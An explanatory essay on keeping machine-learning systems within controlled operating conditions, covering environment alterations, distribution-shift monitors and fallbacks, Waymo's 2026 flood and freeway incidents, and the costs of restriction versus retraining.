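A calculation shows why the control matters. Suppose similarity scores average 80 for pictures of the same person and 50 for pictures of different people. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and the different-person scores have a standard deviation of 5. The gate has to accept about 98% of honest travellers, so its threshold must be two standard deviations of the same-person scores below 80.

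| Standard deviation for the same person | Threshold | Share of impostors who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (pose and light vary) | 60 | About 1 in 44 |
| 5 (pose and light fixed) | 70 | About 1 in 30,000 |

Controlling the pictures would let the gate use a stricter threshold without turning away more honest travellers, although strangers would look as alike as before. The second figure is probably optimistic, because real scores follow a bell curve less closely at the extremes. The rules also cannot control ageing, which is a reason for passports to expire.

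**Crop robots.** A weeding machine photographs plants from above and has to tell the crop from the weeds. Sunlight changes with the hour and the clouds, and the machine casts its own shadow over the plants. A cover called a shroud hangs around the camera to block the sun, and lamps inside it light the plants instead.

Full sunlight is about 100,000 lux. With lamps that supply 20,000 lux and no shroud, the light on the plants ranges from 20,000 lux at night to 120,000 at noon, a factor of six. A shroud that lets through 1% of the sunlight narrows the range to between 20,000 and 21,000 lux. The machine can therefore work at night with a model trained on daytime images taken under the shroud. The shroud moves with the camera, so a farmer doesn't have to alter the field, but it doesn't reduce differences in soil or weeds between farms.

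The figures in these four examples are illustrative. An operator can measure the real effect of an alteration by running the same model on the same plants with the shroud on and off. But if the developer trained the model only on images taken under the shroud, this comparison exaggerates the benefit. A fairer comparison also includes a second model trained on open-air images.

### Roads for automated vehicles

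Engineers have long proposed similar alterations to roads. According to *The long, winding road to fully automated cars*, a forum post on the history, public demonstrations of roads with guide wires continued into the late 1990s, and Volvo was promoting magnets embedded in the road as late as 2014. Like the warehouse markers, wires and magnets guide a vehicle, showing it where the lane is even when snow covers the paint, but they do not detect pedestrians.

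More modest proposals would give automated cars better information about roadworks. Highways Magazine quotes a suggestion that construction workers direct the cars with wireless beacons or apps instead of relying on hand signals. Road authorities would also file construction plans in advance. Waymo's freeway incidents in 2026 show why this could help. Beacons could also reveal unannounced closures, which a list of planned works would miss.

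Beacons would create a new risk, though. If every construction zone in the training data has one, the model may learn a shortcut, recognising the beacon and ignoring the cones. Suppose 95% of crews switch their beacons on, and a car never enters a zone with a working beacon but enters 10% of the others, or 0.5% of all zones. If reliance on beacons raises that 10% to 50%, the car enters 2.5% of all zones. That is still better than 10% with no beacons, but a car is now five times as likely to enter the zone of a crew that forgets its beacon. Developers should therefore train and test the car with the beacons switched off as well.

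So far, California's conditions for lifting Waymo's freeway ban concern what the cars can do, not what road crews install.

Railways have gone much further in rebuilding the route. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that driverless airport trains run behind glass walls and doors, on tracks that no pedestrian route crosses (*Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*). Where the barrier is missing, a person usually takes its place. When a reader objected that London's driverless Docklands Light Railway has open platforms, Brooks replied that each train carries an attendant who controls the doors. He also describes a Tokyo line with glass walls at every station but one, where a member of staff watches the open platforms.

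### When controlled conditions decay

A change to the surroundings works only as long as somebody maintains it. In the inspection example, the threshold was 52 and sound metal read about 60. If the lamp dims by about 13%, sound metal reads below the threshold and the system rejects every part, which staff would notice at once. But if a technician fits a replacement lamp that is 16% too bright, scratches read above 52 and the system passes every scratched part. Nothing looks wrong on the production line, so the fault goes unnoticed until customers complain.

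The other settings have similar weaknesses. Tyres wear away floor markers, and a torn shroud that lets in 20% of the sunlight would double the light on the plants at noon. A border agency may buy new lamps for only some of its gates. These are the same kinds of changes to a sensor or setting that cause trouble at a new site, but they happen at the old one.

Agre and Horswill use the term "background maintenance" for work that keeps surroundings orderly regardless of any immediate goal. In one of their examples, hospital staff periodically disinfect everything because they can't see which surfaces are contaminated. They would continue even if the hospital had no patients for a while.

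An operator can treat lamps and lenses the same way, since gradual dimming is also hard to see. Staff would clean the lens and replace the lamp on fixed dates, and pass a part with a known scratch through the system at the start of each shift. Developers can also train the model on images taken with the lamp at, say, 70% to 130% of its normal brightness. The model then tolerates some dimming, although the task becomes slightly harder to learn.

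### When a model leaves the laboratory

A model trained only in controlled conditions may fail outside them, even if its test scores are nearly perfect. In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) trained networks on 54,306 leaf photographs from the PlantVillage collection. The networks had to choose among 38 combinations of crop and disease, including healthy leaves. Each photograph showed a single leaf, facing up, on a uniform background.

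The best network was right on 99.35% of held-out images from the collection. The team then gathered 121 photographs from online sources such as agricultural advice services. A network that had scored 99.24% on the laboratory images scored only 31.4% on these photographs. Random guessing would score 2.6%, so the network had learned something useful, but it would still mislead a farmer about two times in three.

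This was hard to foresee from the laboratory images. When the team trained on only 20% of them, the best network still scored 98.2% on the rest, and the researchers took this as evidence that it had not overfitted. That was true within PlantVillage, but the result also suggests that the images were so alike that a network could learn nearly everything in the collection from a fifth of them.

Mohanty and colleagues worried that the networks might pick up the lighting or the method of collection, so they also trained versions on grey images and on images with the background removed. The network they tested on the online photographs was trained on images without backgrounds, so it could not have learned to rely on the laboratory background. Its low score must have other causes, which might include the light, the angle or the stage of the disease.

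It is clearer that accuracy fell than by how much. With 121 photographs, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, and the mix of diseases probably differed from that in the collection. The task was also harder than a farmer needs, because the network had to identify the crop as well as the disease, and farmers know what they planted. When it only had to identify the disease, accuracy rose to 47.8% among crops with at least two possible answers, but guessing would have scored 27.3%. The networks are a decade old, and a newer one pretrained on more varied images would probably do better.

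The team's own remedy was to collect more varied images. *PlantDoc* (2019) used this approach, with a dataset of real-life photographs that may show several leaves against different backgrounds and in different light.

The alternative is to reproduce the laboratory's conditions on the farm. An app could ask the farmer to pick one leaf, lay it on a sheet of white paper in the shade and photograph it from directly above. This would cost the developer almost nothing, but it would give the farmer extra work. It might recover much of the lost accuracy, though this would need testing. It would also miss some diseases altogether, since many, as Mohanty and colleagues note, do not show on the upper side of a leaf.

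### When people have to adapt

When Floridi described enveloping, he warned that technologies might shape people's surroundings and then force people to adjust, because that is the best or only way to make things work. In a later talk, *Enveloping the World*, he asked whether technologies would empower people or restrict them in this way.

Whether people should change their behavior to suit self-driving cars became a public dispute in 2018. That March, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona who was walking a bicycle across a road at night, away from a crosswalk. Federal safety regulators said in a preliminary report that the car's sensors had detected her, but that its software had probably treated her as a false alarm. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher whose venture fund had invested in the self-driving company Drive.AI, then told The Verge that many teams' cars could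 handle a person on a pogo stick in a crosswalk, but that bouncing down the middle of a highway would be dangerous anyway. He proposed working with the government to ask people to be "lawful and considerate".

In the Los Angeles Times (2018), Ng defended the idea with two precedents. People learned not to stand on railway tracks, and drivers learned to take care around school buses because children may run out. The practical argument for his view is that the markings and lights at crosswalks make it easier for software to recognise a pedestrian.

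Brooks replied that self-driving cars had been promised to fit into existing streets and eliminate traffic deaths. He argued that if everyone's behaviour could be changed, governments could save many lives immediately by getting people to obey drunk-driving laws. The psychologist Gary Marcus told the Los Angeles Times that Ng was redefining the goal to make the job easier, and that trains already provide transport kept completely apart from people. Streetsblog's *Self-Driving Car Makers Prepare to Blame “Jaywalkers”* (2018) accused technology companies of shifting the blame to pedestrians. Uber and Waymo distanced themselves from the idea and said they aimed to build cars that could handle the world as it is.

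Some critics may have been responding to a stronger claim than Ng made. *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure*, a blog post about an earlier essay by Ng on changing roads and attitudes, says that the media exaggerated the essay's call for new roads. But Ng's precedents, railways and school buses, are weaker than they look. Railway tracks take up a small part of a city, whereas cars use nearly every street. Around school buses, drivers change their behaviour to protect children on foot, which is the reverse of asking pedestrians to protect themselves from cars.

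Pedestrians have been made to adapt to cars before. The historian Peter Norton told the Los Angeles Times that jaywalking became a crime in most of the United States because car makers lobbied for it in the early 1920s, largely to head off speed limits and other rules. That is a precedent for Ng's proposal and for the critics' fear about who would write the rules. Maya Pindeus, who runs a company that models pedestrian behaviour, credited awareness campaigns with helping to cut pedestrian deaths in Germany from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016. Cars, roads and medical care also changed over that period, so the figures do not show how much the campaigns contributed.

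Asking people to change their behavior is also much less reliable than building a wall. If 99% of pedestrians cross only where they should, a car that passes 1,000 of them a day still meets ten who do not. The car must handle those ten, and its developers will have fewer examples of such crossings to learn from. People may even adapt in ways that make the car's task harder. Waymo reported that some pedestrians repeatedly stepped in front of its cars as a prank, apparently because they expected the cars to stop.

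Drive.AI tried changing the car instead, painting its vehicles bright orange and fitting screens that could display messages such as "Waiting for you to cross". This makes the car easier for people to predict and lets them cross as before, but it does not help the car predict what they will do.

Waymo has since built up its driverless taxi service without retraining pedestrians in general, so a service on that scale did not need Ng's shortcut. But the broader objection applies beyond cars. Corriero (2021), in *The Place of Human Beings in the Infosphere*, draws on an old distinction between an environment, to which an animal can only react, and a world, which people can step back from and rebuild. He fears that surroundings designed around digital technology could become so comfortable and enveloping that people merely react to them.

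The fear is hard to test in that form, but it raises the practical question of whether people can refuse a given alteration. A traveller who doesn't want to face the camera at a border gate can go to a staffed desk if the airport has kept one, and the farmer can ignore the app. Someone who has to cross a road can't opt out, and gains nothing from the taxi unless they are riding in it.

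## Detecting when the system has left its permitted conditions

A limit on use protects people only if staff or a monitor detects in time that the system has crossed it. In the running example, restricting the model to good images cut its error rate from 2.8% to 1%, but that assumed the operator could sort good images from poor ones perfectly.

Suppose instead that a monitor catches 90% of the 20,000 poor images and wrongly rejects 5% of the 80,000 good ones. The model then accepts 76,000 good images and 2,000 poor ones. It makes 760 errors on the good images and 200 on the poor ones, or 960 errors in 78,000 images (1.23%). People check the other 22,000 images, including 4,000 good ones that the model could have handled. The table compares this monitor with looser and stricter ones, assuming that people misjudge 3% of the images they check.

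| Monitor | Poor images caught | Good images rejected | Model's error rate | Images people check | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 2.80% | 0 | 2,800 |
| Loose | 70% | 1% | 1.63% | 14,800 | 1,836 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 1.23% | 22,000 | 1,620 |
| Strict | 98% | 20% | 1.06% | 35,600 | 1,748 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1.00% | 20,000 | 1,400 |

The strict setting gives the model its lowest error rate above zero, but it produces more errors overall than the middle setting because it sends more good images to people, who do worse on them than the model. An operator who tracked only the model's error rate would choose the wrong setting.

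With an imperfect monitor, the error rate again depends on the mix of conditions. If poor images rise to 40% in winter, the middle monitor accepts 4,000 of them and the model's error rate rises to 1.59%. These figures assume that the poor images the monitor misses are typical of poor images. If the model gets 20% of those missed images wrong instead of 10%, the error rate at the original mix is 1.49%.

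Operators can use several kinds of check, and each has its own gaps.

| Check | What it examines | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | Light, rain, temperature or position | Conditions nobody listed, and changes between readings |
| Image-quality gate | Brightness, contrast and sharpness | Clear pictures of unfamiliar things |
| Confidence score | How strongly the model prefers one answer | Confident mistakes |
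| Distance score | How far an input's features are from those of the training data | Differences that the features do not record |
| Batch test | Whether recent inputs differ from older ones as a group | Single unusual cases, and concept shift |
| Accuracy estimate without labels | The model's confidence or disagreement between models | Changes in how confidence relates to accuracy |

### Measuring the conditions

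The simplest check is to measure whatever condition has a written limit. The factory shuttle described earlier may run in rain of up to 4 mm an hour, and staff measure the rain with a gauge on a roof. Suppose the gauge reports every ten minutes, the drive to a stop takes five, and in a storm the rate of rain rises by 0.2 mm an hour each minute. Up to 15 minutes could pass between a reading and the shuttle parking, and the rate could rise by 3 mm an hour in that time, so the shuttle has to head for the stop once the gauge reads 1 mm an hour. With a reading every minute, it could wait until 2.8 mm an hour.

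A rain gauge measures rain only where it stands. Waymo (2022) described using its cars as moving weather stations, which let it map fog as it came in from the Pacific and burned off. The cars could also detect drizzle that the local weather radar missed. A fleet can therefore measure conditions on the streets it uses, but only where it already has cars.

Rain is also an indirect measure of the danger. The same downpour may drain away on one street and flood the next.

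### Quality gates and the Thai clinics

A simple image-quality gate measures an image's average brightness and how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, then rejects images that are too dark or too blurred. Developers can also train a second model on images that people have rated as usable or unusable.

This kind of image-quality check would do little about shortcuts, because an X-ray from an unfamiliar hospital may be sharp. It can also reject images that a person could read. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) describe the problems such rejections cause. They interviewed nurses and watched them use Google's retinal screening system at 11 clinics in Thailand.

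Before the clinics had the system, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists, whose answers could take weeks. The system could give a result in minutes. But nurses put 1,838 images through it in the first six months, and it rejected 21% as too poor to grade. Retinal photography works best in a dark room, where the pupils open wide, and only two of the clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken.

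Under the study's rules, a patient with an ungradable image had to see a specialist, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease in it. Some patients had to travel a long way and take another day off work to do so. Nurses spent time retaking pictures, and some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they feared it would cause needless hardship. Slow internet connections made the queues longer.

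If a patient needs one usable image of each eye, a rejection rate of 21% per image would leave between 21% of patients (if both images always fail together) and 38% (if they fail independently) without a full result. IDx-DR gave no result for 4% of patients in its American trial, but that figure counts patients after operators had made repeated attempts, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

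The gate rejected blurred images as its designers intended, because guessing from them could miss disease. But the designers had set its image-quality standard higher than the clinics could routinely meet, and the fallback for rejected images was expensive. Lowering the standard would have required testing the system's accuracy on the additional images. The researchers instead changed the fallback, so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's records before deciding whether to refer the patient. A curtain or a darker room would have reduced the number of rejections.

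### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

*Out-of-distribution detection* means flagging inputs unlike the training data, so that nobody relies on the model's answer. The oldest common method uses the model's own confidence. A classifier gives each class a raw score z, and the *softmax* function turns these into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

A monitor can reject an image if the classifier's largest class probability is below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this method in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2017), but warned that the probabilities can be misleading. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits was 91% confident on average when given random noise.

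The model's probabilities must add up to 1, so it cannot output "none of these". If a cat-and-dog classifier gives a picture of an aeroplane a score of 2 for cat and −1 for dog, its confidence in "cat" is about 95%. Scores of 12 and 9 would give the same confidence, because only the difference between them matters. The energy score instead uses log Σ exp(z_j), where z_j is the score for class j. This is about 2 in the first case and 12 in the second. If real cats and dogs usually produce values around 12, a monitor using the energy score would flag the aeroplane.

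Distance-based methods compare an image's features with those of the training images. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far the features z are from the average μ of a class, in units of their normal variation:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. If an image is one standard deviation from average on one feature and five on another, and the features are uncorrelated, its distance is √(1 + 25), or about 5.1. A simpler method measures the distance to the nearest training images.

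*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared dozens of detection methods under the same conditions. On ImageNet, the easier tests used images clearly different from the familiar ones, such as textures, and the harder tests used object classes that resembled the familiar ones. The table shows how well some of the methods, applied to a standard network, ranked unfamiliar images as stranger than familiar ones, measured by the area under the ROC curve.

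| Method | Similar classes | Clearly different images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| ASH, which simplifies the features before scoring | 0.78 | 0.96 |

Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width. The middle monitor in the running example, which catches 90% of unfamiliar images and wrongly rejects 5% of familiar ones, then needs an area of about 0.98. With the same rate of wrong rejections, a monitor with an area of 0.96 catches about 80% of unfamiliar images, and one with an area of 0.76 catches only about 26%. That last monitor would lower the running example's error rate only from 2.8% to 2.5%. Detecting poor light is a different problem from detecting new classes, so an operator would have to measure these figures locally.

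*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scoring cannot fully solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs. A model trained to tell cats from dogs may be uncertain about a familiar animal because the two classes look alike, yet confident about an aeroplane that shares the features it uses to separate them. Detection based on the model's internal features has the same weakness, because training keeps what distinguishes the known classes and may discard everything else. A network that learned to rely on a marker on X-rays could treat any film with the usual marker as familiar.

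Monitors also commonly reject inputs that the model can handle. A photograph of a dog in snow, for example, may be far from the training data even though the model classifies it correctly. Rejecting every such image would lose the benefit of the broad training described earlier.

### Testing a batch at a time

A single dark image tells an operator little, but a week of darker images may mean that a lamp is failing. Batch tests compare recent inputs with a reference set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for instance, takes one quantity, such as brightness, and finds the largest gap between the share of old images and the share of new images below any given value. With n images in each set, a gap larger than about

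1.36 × √(2/n)

would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if nothing had changed.

The day-and-night detector is 95% accurate by day and 70% accurate at night. If every night image is darker than every day image, a rise in the share of night images produces an equal gap in brightness.

| Images in each set | Smallest rise in night images that triggers the alarm | Loss of accuracy at that point |
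|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 points | 4.8 points |
| 1,000 | 6.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 100,000 | 0.6 points | 0.15 points |

The test shows only that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 images, the detector could lose four points of accuracy without triggering an alarm. With enough data, the test will find a difference between almost any two months, so at 100,000 images the alarm goes off for a change that hardly matters.

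In *Failing Loudly* (2019), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared ways of detecting shifts in image data, and found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a well-known dataset of handwritten digits. Many of the most unusual images were sixes written at a slightly different slant. Even so, ordinary models classify more than 99% of the test digits correctly.

Their best general method ran the images through a trained classifier, then tested the distribution of each of its outputs separately. This focuses the test on differences that affect the model's answers. An operator who runs many tests must also require stronger evidence from each before raising an alarm. Fifty independent tests a day at the 5% level produce an average of 2.5 false alarms a day, while the same tests at the 0.1% level produce about one every 20 days. Tests on one quantity at a time would still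 miss the shift in the earlier cue example.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

The operator mainly wants to know whether the model has become less accurate. Without new labels, the operator can estimate accuracy from the model's average confidence. If a model is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level, its average confidence equals its accuracy.

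*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to estimate a model's accuracy at a new site without labelling cases there. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of labelled cases at the old site. The operator finds the confidence level that 10% of all the labelled cases fall below, say 0.7. If 25% of cases at the new site fall below 0.7, the estimated accuracy there is 75%. In the paper's experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

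A related method trains several models and measures how often they agree. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek et al., 2022) found that when accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data, agreement between models follows nearly the same line. An operator can therefore fit the line and estimate accuracy at the new site without labels from it. But models that rely on the same shortcut will agree even when it makes them wrong.

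The cue example shows how badly confidence can mislead. At the training site, the model's average confidence is 95%, which matches its accuracy. At the new site the cue and the sign agree in only half the cases, so average confidence falls to

0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 77% = 88%

but accuracy falls to 50%. The estimate has the right direction and misses most of the damage. Garg's team proved that no method can avoid this problem in general, because estimating accuracy on unlabelled data needs some assumption about how the data have changed. As the simulated streaming service showed, an estimate that works when customers change their behaviour can fail when the software loses their records.

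An alarm from any of these checks is a reason to label a sample of recent cases and measure accuracy directly. The operator should also label a few cases regularly even when there is no alarm, to catch concept shift. For a driverless car, though, there may be no time to label anything.

### Waymo and the flooded roads

Waymo's approved domain in California has no limit on rain, but a flooded road can stop any car. In early April 2026, floodwater stranded one of its cars in San Antonio, Texas. On 20 April, floodwater swept another into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio (2026). Both cars were empty and nobody was hurt.

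NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, describes how the second car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The failure was therefore in the response to the detection, and a more sensitive flood detector alone might not have prevented it.

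Waymo introduced new limits the same day, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude more of the times and places in which a car was likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. On 24 April its safety board decided to recall 3,791 driving systems. According to the recall report, the new limits were an interim remedy and Waymo was still developing the final one.

These limits depended partly on knowing where flooding was likely, and official alerts can help with that. In December 2025, Waymo paused its San Francisco service because of a flash flood warning (KTVU, *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*). But on 20 May 2026, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded street and stopped there for about an hour. Waymo said the roads flooded before the National Weather Service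 had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory. Waymo uses such alerts, among other signals, to prepare its fleet, according to *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026).

It is unclear whether the Atlanta street was one of the higher-speed roads that the interim limits targeted. Either way, the warning came too late to keep the car away, and the car's own response left it standing in the water. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that only one car needed recovery, while "a handful" were "temporarily waylaid" (*Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause*, 2026).

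Waymo then relied on a much wider restriction, stopping its Atlanta service and, with more storms forecast, pausing service in Austin, Dallas and Houston. CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities* also lists San Antonio as paused. Atlanta service resumed after a week. The Journal-Constitution described San Antonio as still paused, but also reported a company statement that service had resumed in every paused city.

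Pausing service based on a forecast avoids the delay of waiting for floods to appear, but it means refusing every trip, including those on dry streets. The pause still has to start early enough. On 18 November, a storm dropped 2.31 inches of rain on central San Francisco. Waymo said it had tracked the storm for hours and reduced its fleet, but it did not suspend service until after 11 a.m., and at least five cars became stuck on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Service resumed the next day.

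Waymo acted sooner before the next storms, suspending its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November after several days of discussing the forecast with the city. It gave no date for the service's return. The Los Angeles Times mentioned the tighter weather limits and Waymo's work on further software safeguards, but no finished remedy. Seven months after the San Antonio incident, there was no public sign of a final fix, although one could have appeared in a filing without attracting press coverage. The freeway recall, by contrast, had a software remedy within weeks, but it later proved insufficient.

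### What happens after the alarm

The floods also show why an operator has to design the fallback as carefully as the monitor. Stopping is safe in many places, but *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) described a car that stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few lanes still open. Another car stopped at a flooded junction with a passenger inside. Infobae reported that remote staff needed half an hour to move it to the right-hand lane.

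A car has to detect water early enough to stop before reaching it. At 40 mph it travels about 18 metres a second. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 49 metres to stop. A monitor that recognises deep water only from 30 metres away can slow the car but cannot keep it out of the water. At 20 mph the stopping distance falls to about 14 metres, so the same monitor can stop the car in time if it drives at that speed whenever flooding is possible.

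Where the fallback is a person, the operator also needs enough staff for emergencies, not just for average demand, because one storm or power cut affects many cars at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every ten hours, and each request takes three minutes. The fleet produces 100 requests an hour, which is five people's work. If every car requests help every half hour during an emergency, the same fleet needs 100 people.

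In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars could cross junctions with dark traffic lights but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe. The outage produced so many requests that these safety checks became backlogged, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

A system also needs a rule for returning to normal use. If the shuttle stops when rain exceeds 4 mm an hour and restarts as soon as the rain drops below that rate, it may stop and start repeatedly. Its engineers could require the rain to stay below 2 mm an hour for half an hour before the shuttle restarts. They could also test the whole sequence by feeding the monitor a false reading of heavy rain, then checking that the shuttle reaches its stop and that a driver answers the call.

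## Deciding between a broader model and a narrower environment

An operator who restricts a system, as Waymo did before the storms, gives up some useful work to avoid some errors, and can compare the two in money. It pays to exclude a condition when the model's expected cost of error there exceeds the cost of the fallback, including the fallback's own errors:

p_m × C > c + p_f × C

Here C is the cost of one error and c is the cost of handing one case to the fallback. The model's error rate in that condition is p_m, and the fallback's is p_f.

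In the running example, suppose an error costs $50, passing an image to a person costs $4, and people make no errors. The operator should exclude any condition in which the model's error rate is above 4/50, or 8%. The model gets 10% of poor images wrong, which costs an average of $5 an image, $1 more than using a person. Errors on good images cost an average of only 50 cents an image, so the operator should leave those to the model.

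| Response | Errors a month | Images people check | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted use | 2,800 | 0 | $140,000 |
| Perfect restriction to good images | 800 | 20,000 | $120,000 |
| Restriction with the middle monitor | 960 | 22,000 | $136,000 |
| Retraining that cuts the error rate on poor images to 3% | 1,400 | 0 | $70,000 plus its price |
| Lighting that brings every image to a 1% error rate | 1,000 | 0 | $50,000 plus its price |

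The imperfect monitor loses $16,000 of the $20,000 that a perfect restriction would save. About $14,000 of that pays people to check good images the model could have handled, and the other $2,000 comes from poor images the monitor missed. Of the three monitors in the previous section, the middle one produced the fewest errors, but the loose one costs less at these prices ($128,800). The strict one costs $176,400, which is more than having no restriction.

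The assumption that people make no errors also matters. If they get 3% of poor images wrong, as in the earlier calculations, even a perfect restriction would cost $150,000. It would still halve the number of errors, but avoiding each one would cost more than $50.

### What retraining and lighting are worth

An operator should pay no more for an improvement than it saves compared with the cheapest option already available. For an operator who uses the middle monitor, retraining is worth up to $66,000 a month and lighting up to $86,000. These values can't be added together. An operator who has installed the lighting gains nothing from retraining for poor conditions, and one who has retrained the model gains only another $20,000 a month from the lighting. After retraining, the restriction also costs more than it saves, because a 3% error rate costs $1.50 an image and a person costs $4.

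Suppose retraining costs an average of $60,000 a month over the model's useful life, regardless of how many sites use it, and lighting costs $30,000 a month at each site. The next table gives total monthly costs in thousands of dollars.

| Situation | Unrestricted | Middle monitor | Retraining | Lighting | People check everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site, 100,000 images, $50 an error | 140 | 136 | 130 | 80 | 400 |
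| One site, 10,000 images, $50 an error | 14 | 13.6 | 67 | 35 | 40 |
| Ten sites, 100,000 images each, $50 an error | 1,400 | 1,360 | 760 | 800 | 4,000 |
| One site, 100,000 images, $10 an error | 28 | 98 | 74 | 40 | 400 |
| One site, 100,000 images, $500 an error | 1,400 | 568 | 760 | 530 | 400 |

Lighting is cheapest at a single busy site. At a small site neither improvement pays for itself, so the operator does best with the monitor. With more than six busy sites, retraining becomes cheaper than lighting because the developer pays for it only once. When errors cost little, the operator does best to leave the model as it is. When an error costs more than $400, the model's expected errors cost more than a person does, even with good images, so the model is worth using only if people make mistakes too. In the last row, a human error rate of 0.3% would be enough to make lighting the cheapest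 option again.

The ten-site result assumes that one retrained model works equally well everywhere, but the evidence on new sites gives little reason to expect that. If the operator also spends $5,000 a month at each site on testing the retrained model, retraining costs less than lighting only when there are more than 12 sites.

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that retraining should be a late resort. They would first examine the model to find where it works, and retrain only if a gap poses a severe risk and engineers cannot deal with it more effectively in another way. This is partly because more data may cost more than it is worth, and partly because each new version may fail in different places, so engineers have to revisit the safety measures around it. Their position paper includes no experiment, and they are unsure how feasible the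 examination would be. Their advice suits a single safety-critical system better than a model that an operator runs at ten sites, which share the cost of retraining.

### Errors that fall on other people

An operator that counts only its own losses will restrict a system too little. Suppose $30 of each $50 error falls on the operator and $20 on others. Using the model on a poor image then costs the operator an average of $3 in errors, which is less than the $4 it costs to have a person handle the image. The operator therefore keeps using the model, even though the average loss to everyone is $5.

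Driverless taxis can inconvenience other drivers, who have no part in deciding whether to keep the service running. In the November floods, San Francisco drivers had to go around a Waymo car that had stopped in a crosswalk, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

But refusing a trip can also reduce safety, because the passenger may take a car with a human driver instead. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes across 270 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. If so, switching to human drivers in bad weather would prevent injuries only if the weather raised the risk for Waymo's cars more than five times as much as it raised the risk for human drivers. A flooded street could easily exceed that multiple, but we can't tell from Waymo's figure whether it does, because the figure is an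 average over the conditions in which Waymo chose to drive. The figure is also the company's own.

### Data that a restricted system does not collect

A system kept out of hard conditions may never gather the data it needs to handle them. Whether this happens depends on the fallback. In the image example, people supply the correct answer for every image they check. If the operator stores those answers, the middle monitor produces about 18,000 labelled poor images a month for retraining. The operator can also run the model on these images, without acting on its output, to see whether its error rate has dropped below 8%.

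A taxi that stays in its depot collects no data, so Waymo pays people to drive or supervise test cars in conditions it doesn't yet serve. Fish reported that humans were still in the driver's seat in Denver during the mild winter before the launch. Hunt (2026) reports in *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* that the company began with manual driving in Philadelphia in the summer of 2025 and moved to autonomous driving with a person on board in December.

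Supervised tests don't reveal every problem. When the person supervising takes over, engineers have to work out what the car would have done next. Some problems appear mainly with paying passengers. Hunt's report mentions snowbanks at drop-off points, where Waymo lets riders ask the car to pull further ahead.

A restriction can be hard to lift if it also limits testing, as the freeway ban does. California's order covers driverless testing as well as passenger trips, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026), so Waymo cannot use driverless cars on the state's freeways to gather the proof that the state wants. Waymo said it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, but Engadget mentions such tests only outside California, where road crews may mark closures differently.

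Far fewer cars can now collect the evidence. Suppose that before the ban, a fleet of 4,000 cars passed 1,000 construction zones a week. Twenty supervised cars driving the same way would pass about five a week, and would need more than a year to reach the 299 zones discussed earlier. Testers can shorten this considerably by seeking out roadworks, but they will then see mostly closures announced in advance.

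### Who loses the service

People outside the permitted area bear much of the burden of a restriction. In Los Angeles, Waymo's service area had grown to 210 square miles by November 2026 but still excluded the international airport, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). In a University of Southern California survey of county residents conducted between February and May 2026 (USC Schaeffer Center, 2026), fewer than 5% had used a Waymo, compared with nearly 28% who had used a conventional service such as Uber or Lyft (Daily Trojan's *USC finds new trends in Waymo data*, 2026).

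Kyla Thomas, who works on the survey, said that people in some parts of the county could not get a Waymo to come to their neighbourhood. But the low figure may also have other causes. Younger people and graduates were more likely to have used the service, and only 9% of respondents felt safe from accidents in a Waymo, compared with 12% in an Uber or Lyft. Comparing residents inside and outside the service boundary would help separate these explanations.

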